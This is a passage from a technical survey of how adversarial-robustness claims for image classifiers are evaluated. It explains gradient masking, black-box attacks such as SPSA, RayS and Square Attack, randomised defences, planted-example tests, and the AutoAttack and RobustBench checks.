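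To explain this pattern, the researchers compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust substitutes than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures differed. BASES may have improved partly because one of its robust substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target Swin-L with the same kind of training. GHOST also improved, but it did not use Swin-B.

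When an attack fails to transfer from a standard substitute to a robust model, the failure is very weak evidence that the model's white-box result is sound. GHOST's 0.5% success rate on Swin-L was due more to a poor choice of substitute than to the model's robustness. Even with robust substitutes, BASES succeeded only about half as often as AutoAttack.

A robust substitute isn't always enough, because some attacks alter it before using it. LGV continues training the substitute at a high learning rate and collects several versions along the way. Ten of these versions had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack, compared with an average of 51.5% for ten of GHOST's variations of the same network. LGV's success rate on Swin-L was only 1.6% with the robust substitute, little better than the 1.1% with a standard one.

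## Proposed defences that hide gradients or answer at random

The gradient masking in Mądry's MNIST network arose by accident during training. Many published defences instead add a component that makes gradients useless, such as a rounding step or random noise, and their papers report high accuracy under gradient attacks. Black-box attacks exposed weaknesses in several of these defences. They also missed flaws that a better gradient attack later found, and they can make a weak defence look strong when the model's outputs are random.

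### Five warning signs and a checklist

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a model may be masking its gradients:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
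5. A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

The third sign is easy to check, because with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that one defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget. The defence combined many networks through an error-correcting code, and its software computed a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and ran PGD with a margin loss and several restarts. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%, without any black-box attack.

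In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) draw on experience with such defences to provide a checklist for evaluations. They recommend at least one gradient-free attack that uses scores and one decision-based attack. Decision-based attacks are slower, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident. For example, rounding a model's class probabilities to 0 or 1 removes the small score changes that a score-based attack relies on, but it doesn't change the labels that a decision-based attack uses.

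The checklist also includes comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack that does better on average can still miss adversarial examples that a gradient-free attack finds. This should happen on very few images. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not.

*Sabre*, a more recent defence, failed many of these items. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), its evaluation did not include gradient-free attacks, decision-based attacks or random noise. The published results showed the first warning sign, because accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under the single step of FGSM. Fixing one line of the code broke the defence.

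### Estimating a gradient from scores

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted an older optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), to attack models without using their gradients. SPSA draws a random pattern v that contains +1 or −1 for every pixel value. It queries the model on both sides of the current image x and computes

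g = v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δ),

where f is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and δ is the size of the change. The algorithm averages g over many patterns, takes a step that lowers f, and projects the result back into the budget, as PGD does.

For the linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the pattern (1, 1) changes the score by 7 per unit, so the gradient estimate is (7, 7). The pattern (1, −1) changes the score by −1 per unit, which gives (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the exact gradient.

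*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that SPSA needs only two queries to estimate the gradient, whatever the image size, instead of two for every pixel value. But a single estimate is very noisy in high dimensions, so the attack still needs many estimates.

SPSA can also work where the true gradient is zero, as it is at (2, 1) when the linear classifier first rounds its inputs to whole numbers. With δ = 0.6, the first pattern's two queries round to (3, 2) and (1, 0), and the second pattern's to (3, 0) and (1, 2). The scores are 12, −2, 4 and 6, and the averaged estimate is (5, 6.67), which points in the same direction as (3, 4). With δ = 0.3, every query rounds back to (2, 1) and the estimate is zero. The attack therefore depends on a suitable δ, and Carlini and colleagues caution that SPSA's many settings can be hard to tune.

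Uesato and colleagues re-evaluated four defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples, and one that they did not. The budgets are 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
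| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | PGD on the whole model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Averaged gradients | 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. This takes many optimisation steps, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it uses only the model's final output.

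Breaking two of the four broken defences did not require a gradient-free attack. One of them, the denoising network, was fully differentiable, but its developers had tested it only with a transfer-based attack, using adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. Those examples barely affected its accuracy, but ordinary white-box PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced it to zero.

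Adversarial training passed because SPSA was weaker than PGD overall, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for a later adversarially trained model, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. That SPSA run used a batch size of 8,192 for 40 iterations, which amounts to at least 327,680 queries per image.

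### k-winners-take-all

Some defences mask gradients on purpose. A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 2.0 and 1.9 and k is 1, the layer passes on (2.0, 0). Raising the second output by 0.2 changes the result to (0, 2.1), so a tiny change in the input can cause a large jump in later layers. The gradient at any point describes only the small region before the next jump.

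The defence's developers reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. For black-box attacks, they tested only a transfer-based attack, which they called the strongest kind, and did not try score-based or decision-based ones. Tramèr and colleagues object that transfer-based attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claimed accuracy of 50% or less.

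When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps against k-winners-take-all, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the overall slope of the loss by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the current image. After 100 steps with this estimate, accuracy was 0% on the normally trained network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone usually leaves about half of the images correctly classified at this budget, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of its benefit.

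It is less clear whether this counts as a success for black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues proposed estimating the slope from differences in the model's output, which would need only queries, but their published formula averages the model's gradients at the random points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) classifies their attack as white-box and notes that they did not test the query-based version. The gradient at a single point was a poor guide in this case, but the result does not show that a decision-based attack would have exposed the defence.

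### RayS and two falsely robust training methods

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) reports the clearest published successes for a decision-based attack. The attack is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, so it considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It searches for the pattern of signs, one for each value, that reaches the decision boundary at the shortest distance.

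RayS starts with every sign positive, then proceeds as follows:

1. It flips the signs in one block of the image.
2. It queries the model once in the new direction, at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is correct, it undoes the flip.
3. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction. A binary search finds the new distance, and the attack keeps the flip.

The blocks start large and shrink during the search, eventually to single pixel values. The second step saves many queries because most flips do not help, and the attack can reject each of those with one query.

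For the linear classifier at (2, 1), moving along (1, 1) or (−1, 1) raises the score, so neither direction reaches the boundary. Flipping the second sign of the starting pattern (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which lowers the score by 1 per unit and reaches the boundary at a distance of 5. Flipping the first sign as well gives (−1, −1), which reaches it at 5/7, the minimum ℓ∞ distance. Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a pattern that no single flip can improve. Flipping two signs together might still improve it, so the result need not be the minimum.

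They tested five training methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. The other three were newer methods that had reported higher robust accuracy. Here "PGD, margin" is PGD with the C&W margin loss instead of cross-entropy:

| Training | PGD | PGD, margin | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
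|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 70.4% | 54.8% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

The three newer methods are the most robust under PGD, but under RayS they are all less robust than the two older ones. RayS is slightly weaker than the gradient attacks on the older methods, as expected of an attack that uses only predicted labels.

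HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) would have been a much less useful check. On Feature Scatter it left 70.0% accuracy, almost the same as PGD, and on Sensible Adversarial Training it left higher accuracy than PGD did. It beat PGD on Adversarial Interpolation, but by less than five percentage points. HSJA was far weaker than PGD on the two older methods, so even similar accuracy under the two attacks was suspicious. But a researcher who checked only whether HSJA lowered accuracy further than PGD would have found little wrong.

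Chen and Gu suggest that RayS succeeded because it doesn't use a loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Two images that both have 50% for the correct class therefore have the same loss, even if one has 45% for a single rival and the other has the rest spread evenly over nine rivals. The first image is much closer to changing label. RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly.

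The results for score-based attacks support this explanation. SignHunter, which uses cross-entropy, left 67.3% accuracy on Feature Scatter and 73.6% on Adversarial Interpolation, close to the results for ordinary PGD. Square Attack, which uses the margin, left 55.3% and 69.0%, close to the results for PGD with the margin loss. Score-based attacks don't use the model's gradients, but they can still fail if they optimise the same misleading loss.

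Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found the same problem with SPSA. Accuracy under PGD and SPSA was 67.5% and 67.0% respectively for Feature Scatter, and 73.5% and 73.0% for Adversarial Interpolation. AutoAttack, which is mostly white-box, reduced both defences to 39.0%. RayS had therefore found most, but not all, of the hidden weakness, although the two experiments may have used different images.

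SPSA did even worse on a network that Gomes trained with clipped gradients. The network's accuracy was 41% under SPSA, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Gomes used only 256 samples and 15 iterations for SPSA, so a longer run might have done better.

Other warning signs were visible without any black-box attack. When Gomes doubled the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy under PGD fell only from 73.5% to 70.0%. The accuracy of a published defence without signs of gradient masking fell from 59.0% to 33.0%. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD still failed on 4% of the images for Adversarial Interpolation.

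### A defence that passed the check and still failed

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested their defence for gradient masking in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019). Their classifiers, first presented in 2018, estimate how probable an image would be if it belonged to each class, then combine these estimates into a prediction. The estimates rely on random samples, ten per class by default.

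On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the accuracy of four versions of the classifier was between 2.3% and 29.7% under PGD and between 55.9% and 79.0% under SPSA. On a CIFAR-10 subset containing only aeroplanes and frogs, accuracy was between 67.3% and 83.9% under PGD and between 95.2% and 96.4% under SPSA. Adversarial examples from substitute models were also less effective than direct PGD. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness of their classifiers.

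Tramèr and colleagues later broke the version that had seemed most robust. Its class scores combined four terms, but only one differed much between classes, so their attack aimed PGD at that term. It used 100 random samples instead of 10 to reduce noise in the gradient. The attack cut accuracy on MNIST to below 5% at the same budget of 0.3, compared with 29.7% under the earlier PGD attack and 79.0% under SPSA. It also cut accuracy to below 5% on a CIFAR-10 version at 8/255.

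The black-box attacks had been weaker than PGD, so the defence looked sound by the second warning sign. But the original PGD attack was also weak, and comparing two weak attacks can't reveal adversarial examples that both miss. The third sign pointed to a problem, because the published attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero on MNIST even at a budget of 0.5.

SPSA was also poorly suited to this defence because it subtracts one score from another, and the model's scores varied so much that much of the difference can be noise. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly gave the MNIST model the same unchanged image, it returned a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time.

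### Random defences in a benchmark of 15 attacks

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of randomness on a larger scale, with 15 attacks on 16 models, eight each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of the CIFAR-10 defences, random self-ensemble, injects noise into the network and averages several predictions. Another, adaptive diversity promoting, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and uses no randomness when classifying. These are the accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random starting point:

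| Attack | Information | Adversarial training | Random self-ensemble | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Gradients | 48.3% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| NATTACK | Scores | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.4% |
| SPSA | Scores | 61.1% | 78.7% | 9.7% |
| NES | Scores | 65.5% | 79.7% | 12.1% |
| BIM on a substitute | Transfer | 70.2% | 60.0% | 71.4% |

The check worked as intended on the diverse ensemble. Accuracy under NATTACK, which learns a distribution of successful perturbations from the model's scores, was a fifth of the accuracy under BIM, so BIM had overestimated the ensemble's robustness.

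By contrast, the score-based attacks overstate the robustness of the random self-ensemble. SPSA left 78.7% accuracy, compared with 86.1% on clean images, while BIM left 23.5%. Under SPSA alone, the random defence appears more robust than adversarial training, but under BIM it is only about half as robust. The median distances differ even more, at 0.018 for BIM and 0.208 for SPSA.

The transfer-based attack did better than SPSA on this defence but worse on the other two. Its substitute model is deterministic, so the target's noise cannot disturb the search.

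The random self-ensemble also resisted the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary decision-based attack, both of which Dong and colleagues ran in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, the two randomised defences kept higher accuracy than the other six in most tests with score-based and decision-based attacks. Carlini and colleagues had already identified randomised models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

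### How random labels mislead a search

Decision-based attacks use binary search to locate the boundary, and one unlucky label can ruin it. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 1.1 along some line, and the search begins with the interval from 0 to 8. The table compares a search without noise to one in which noise flips the first label:

| Query | Distance and label, no noise | Remaining interval | Distance and label, first one flipped | Remaining interval |
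|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, wrong class | 0 to 4 | 4, correct class | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 2, wrong class | 0 to 2 | 6, wrong class | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 1, correct class | 1 to 2 | 5, wrong class | 4 to 5 |
| 4 | 1.5, wrong class | 1 to 1.5 | 4.5, wrong class | 4 to 4.5 |

The second search will end near 4, almost four times the true distance, because it never returns to the part of the line it has ruled out. If noise flips each label with 10% probability, a ten-query search gets every label right only 35% of the time. Querying each point five times and taking the majority label raises this to 92%, but takes 50 queries.

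Assuming a constant rate of 10% is also too optimistic. Near the boundary the two classes have almost equal scores, so even slight noise makes the label nearly random, and a majority vote needs far more repetitions. Mistakes there matter less, because the search is already close to the right distance.

Noise can also make the measured distance too small. If the model returns a wrong class at a point it normally classifies correctly, the search will stop short of the boundary and report an adversarial example that usually doesn't work. On the generative MNIST classifier, an attacker could resubmit the unchanged image until the classifier got it wrong, which would give a distance of zero. A fair test therefore has to run each final image through the model several more times.

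HSJA estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of small random steps, which is harder still. On a flat boundary, let s be the typical change in score from a step, divided by the typical size of the noise in the score. When s is small, the useful part of each label shrinks in proportion to s while the random part stays the same, so the attack needs about 1/s² times as many queries for the same accuracy. If the noise is ten times as large as the change in score, an estimate that would have taken 10,000 queries takes about a million.

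Larger steps would increase s, but they would also increase the bias where the boundary is curved, so an attacker with few queries may have no good step size.

A white-box attacker has a much easier task. If the linear classifier adds random noise to its score, the label near the boundary becomes unpredictable, but the gradient is (3, 4) on every run. In a real network the gradient may vary between runs, but the attacker can average it over many runs to estimate the gradient of the average loss. Uesato and colleagues used this method against random resizing and padding, and Dong and colleagues used it for their white-box attacks on random defences.

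Averaging over a defence's randomness does not help if the attack optimises the wrong objective. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. Its developers had already tried PGD with averaged gradients, and few of those attacks succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the image so that its logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged that objective over the noise. This attack reduced the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to zero.

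Researchers who control the model can also hold its random numbers fixed during an attack, and the 2019 checklist recommends confirming that attacks succeed when the numbers are fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with the generative MNIST classifier, PGD succeeded on every image. A binary search would also work normally, because repeated queries would return the same label. The resulting adversarial examples might depend on those particular random numbers, so the researcher still needs to test the examples with new ones.

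### Defences aimed only at queries

Some randomised defences are meant to stop only attackers who send queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies one that randomises the network's internal features. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes a defence aimed more narrowly at score-based attacks.

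Resisting query-based attacks is a legitimate goal for a company that keeps its model private. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by the attacks it is claimed to resist, so a successful white-box attack would not refute a claim limited to query-based attacks. But when a query-based attack fails on a model that hides gradients or answers at random, the failure provides very little evidence about the distance to the decision boundary, because the defence may only have disrupted the search.

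Even under the narrower claim, an attacker may know how the defence works and adapt to it. Against random labels, they can repeat queries and take a majority vote, or switch to a transfer-based attack, which did better than SPSA on Dong and colleagues' random self-ensemble. If a defence distorts the scores but leaves the predicted label unchanged, a decision-based attack such as RayS receives the same answers as before. Decision-based attacks are therefore a natural test for any defence against score-based attacks.

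### Planting an adversarial example

When a black-box attack finds nothing new, the researcher needs to know whether the attack could have found a nearby adversarial example if one existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing this by modifying the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then running the same attack on the modified model.

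For each test image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted budget, and one or more points exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all of them through the original network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the original image and the inner points belong to one class and the points at the limit to the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
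4. Attack the new classifier and record whether the attack finds a point of the second class within the budget.

Most of the network is unchanged, so a component that hinders the attack in the original model should usually hinder it in the modified model too. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to reach a success rate of at least 95%. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test is uninformative.

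The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed a test of whether their attacks could find a planted adversarial example. For one defence with no previously discovered weakness, the attack found the example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack found the planted example every time. Accuracy on the real defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

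The two evaluations that wrongly passed each show a limit of the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had set it to move away from the predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on images that were already misclassified. The test could not detect this because its own two-class models classify every clean image correctly. The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter, where random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. RayS, a decision-based attack, had exposed that defence two years earlier, so the planted test can't replace attacks of that kind.

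The test works with any kind of attack, however, so it can show whether a decision-based attack is strong enough to be informative. If HSJA cannot find a planted example on a randomised network, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, and the result depends on how hard the planted examples are to find. On one defence, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under a stronger version of PGD, and 0.71% under the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB). When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the new decision boundary closer to the planted points, the success rates of both PGD attacks dropped, but FAB still found every planted point.

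## Gradient-free attacks in standard attack ensembles

A poor choice of attacks can make a weak defence look strong, so AutoAttack uses a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, none of which needs tuning. Scionis and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks. The black-box attack, Square Attack, uses the model's class scores but not its gradients, so it is not decision-based. In AutoAttack's first large test, Square Attack was the strongest of the four on almost every MNIST network, but on only one network for any other dataset.

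### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed poor evaluations on badly chosen step sizes, unsuitable losses and a lack of variety in attacks, since most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the budget ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and APGD checks progress at set points, such as after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

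AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses. One is cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very large. The other is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and 5 belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, doesn't change the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 41.2% with DLR. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR against each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

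The third attack is FAB, the white-box minimum-norm attack that Croce and Hein introduced in 2019. In a fixed-budget test, it succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB, also with nine target classes, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much memory on ImageNet.

Square Attack is the fourth and last attack in the set, and it runs once with up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein included it because it neither uses nor estimates a gradient, so it should fail on different models and images from the other three.

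AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Sensible Adversarial Training had accuracies of 56.6%, 35.9%, 35.4% and 61.3% under the individual attacks, but 34.2% under all four together. The software saves time by running the attacks in sequence and applying each one only to images on which the earlier attacks failed.

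### Random squares at the edge of the budget

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based their method on random search, an optimisation technique from the 1960s. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε.
2. It picks a square at a random position. For each colour channel, it sets the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
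3. It queries the model and computes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stops when the label changes or the queries run out.

With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image shrink from 29 pixels a side to 4. This lets the attack explore quickly at first and make finer adjustments later.

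The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows why the attack needs scores. The original input is (2, 1), the budget is 0.8 and the starting perturbation is (0.8, −0.8), which gives a score of 4.2. Each "square" here is a single pixel. Flipping the sign of the perturbation on the second pixel raises the score to 10.6, so the attack undoes the change. Flipping the sign on the first pixel instead lowers the score to −0.6, which changes the class. An attacker who saw only labels would see the same label at scores of 4.2 and 10.6, and could not tell that the point scoring 4.2 was closer to changing class.

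The result, (−0.8, −0.8), is not the minimum perturbation, because (−0.71, −0.71) is enough to reach the boundary. With a budget of 3, Square Attack could return (−3, −3), more than four times the minimum, and still succeed. To estimate a distance with Square Attack, a researcher would have to run it at several budgets.

Its perturbations also differ from minimum-norm ones. At a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, nearly every pixel value changes by eight brightness levels, forming coloured stripes and blocks. Such a perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, while the Boundary Attack's median on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.13.

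Square perturbations suit convolutional networks because a filter responds most strongly when the whole area it covers changes. If an attack can change 36 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside the changed area at 16 positions for a 6 × 6 square, 14 for a 4 × 9 rectangle, and none for a 2 × 18 strip. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average. The average rose to 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changes over random pixels and chose each sign independently.

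The ℓ2 version can't change each pixel independently, because the perturbation's total ℓ2 norm has to stay within the budget. It removes the perturbation from one square window and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in another.

This ability to concentrate the perturbation helps on Mądry's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, whose threshold filters ignore small changes to black pixels. The table gives the network's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Bandits and SignHunter are score-based, like Square Attack, and each of the three had 10,000 queries per image:

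| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

SignHunter did worst because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which is too small to pass the filters' threshold. A gradient-free attack can therefore fail on the same network as PGD if it also spreads its changes too thinly. Square Attack's 16.7% is close to the 14.0% that the Boundary Attack left on another ℓ∞-trained network of this design. On these networks, then, seeing scores gave no clear advantage over seeing only labels.

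### Where Square Attack was the strongest

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. These are some of the accuracies, all for ℓ∞ budgets:

| Dataset | Training or defence | Best single gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mądry's adversarial training | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| MNIST | Training on attacks from a generator network | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
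| MNIST | Training for provable robustness | 94.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry's adversarial training | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature Scatter | 37.3% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-winners-take-all | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

On eight of the nine MNIST networks, Square Attack lowered accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points further than any single gradient attack did. The ninth network had almost no robustness, and several attacks reduced its accuracy to about zero. The gradient attacks added very little to Square Attack's results. In a test set of 10,000 images, the three gradient attacks together fooled Mądry's network on only six images that Square Attack had missed.

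The provably robust network gives an independent check because a verifier had shown that its accuracy at this budget is at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 94.88%, 1.56 points above that bound. Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%, closing more than half of the gap.

Threshold filters are a likely reason for the MNIST results, but nobody has shown that all eight networks contain them.

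Of the 40 models for other datasets, Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy only on k-winners-take-all, the defence that makes a network's output jump when the input changes slightly. FAB found no adversarial examples on this network, the better APGD run reduced accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries each, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a 500-image sample. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which used gradients, reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so a single run of Square Attack still greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

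Square Attack alone would have overstated the robustness of most other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It left 88.6% accuracy on an ensemble of networks trained to make different errors, while APGD with cross-entropy left 0.2%. On the three training methods that RayS had exposed, Square Attack left 59.1% to 66.9% accuracy, well above what RayS left, although RayS could use eight times as many queries. APGD with DLR left only 35.9% to 37.5% on these methods, so AutoAttack exposed them through a better loss rather than its gradient-free attack.

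### Restarts can make up for a poor gradient

The MNIST results do not mean that gradients are useless on these networks. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced a white-box attack, GAMA, that changes PGD's loss to

(highest wrong probability − correct probability) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²,

where p is the vector of class probabilities. The last term rewards any change in the model's output, which smooths the loss and helps the attack choose a direction early on. The weight λ falls to zero during the run, so the attack ends by optimising the margin alone.

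Two published networks trained with TRADES show how much harder the search is on MNIST. On the CIFAR-10 network, a single 100-step run of the gradient attack GAMA left 53.3% accuracy, and its most thorough version, with 20 restarts, left 53.0%, so restarts hardly helped. Square Attack was clearly weaker, leaving 59.4%.

On the MNIST network, GAMA reduced robust accuracy to 92.57% after 1,000 restarts. Square Attack had already reduced it to 92.58% with 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, and to 92.97% with AutoAttack's single run of 5,000 queries. No single gradient attack in AutoAttack got below 93.58%. Gradient-based search could therefore find about as many adversarial examples as random search, but only after many restarts. When a black-box attack beats one run of PGD, the cause may be that PGD stopped too early or that the gradient is uninformative.

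Reports of new defences can hide this comparison. Sriramanan and colleagues also proposed a training method, and their main results for it give AutoAttack's combined accuracy, with the separate gradient-free results in a supplement. The combined figure gives the lowest accuracy found but does not show which attack was responsible.

### What happens when Square Attack wins

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a set of public leaderboards that rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On the k-winners-take-all defense, Square Attack reduced accuracy to more than ten points below what the gradient attacks had left, and they took this as a sign that even AutoAttack's accuracy figure was too high. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one confirmed this, lowering accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

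They then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack. As of October 2021, it appeared whenever Square Attack lowered the accuracy remaining after the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in a test set of 10,000. RobustBench flags such a model as potentially unreliable, and its maintainers run further attacks adapted to the defence. Of more than 120 evaluations at that time, only the one for k-winners-take-all was flagged. The same rule would probably have flagged most of the eight MNIST networks, but RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard.

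RobustBench still used the warning in 2026. It invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness, according to a copy of its project description stored that June by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The leaderboard also lists AutoAttack's accuracy figure for each model alongside the lowest anyone has found.

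The absence of a warning is weak evidence by itself, because Square Attack may have failed too. RobustBench reduces this risk by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop during classification. Croce and colleagues explain that black-box attacks are generally weaker than gradient attacks, so they are a poor substitute when the gradient is zero. They add that randomness weakens both kinds of attack.

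AutoAttack has a separate version for randomized defences. It averages 20 gradients for each APGD step, and its Square Attack keeps a change only if the average loss over 20 runs improves. This version omits FAB because FAB's perturbations end so close to the boundary that a little noise can restore the correct label. On an ensemble of noisy networks with 82.4% clean accuracy, accuracy was 78.6% under Square Attack and 48.8% under APGD. A warning that triggers only when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks would rarely trigger on such a model.

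Users can also choose the wrong version of AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that the standard version, including FAB, failed on a simple randomised ensemble, and that the software gave only an easily missed warning recommending the version for random defences.

### How much gradient attacks differ in quality

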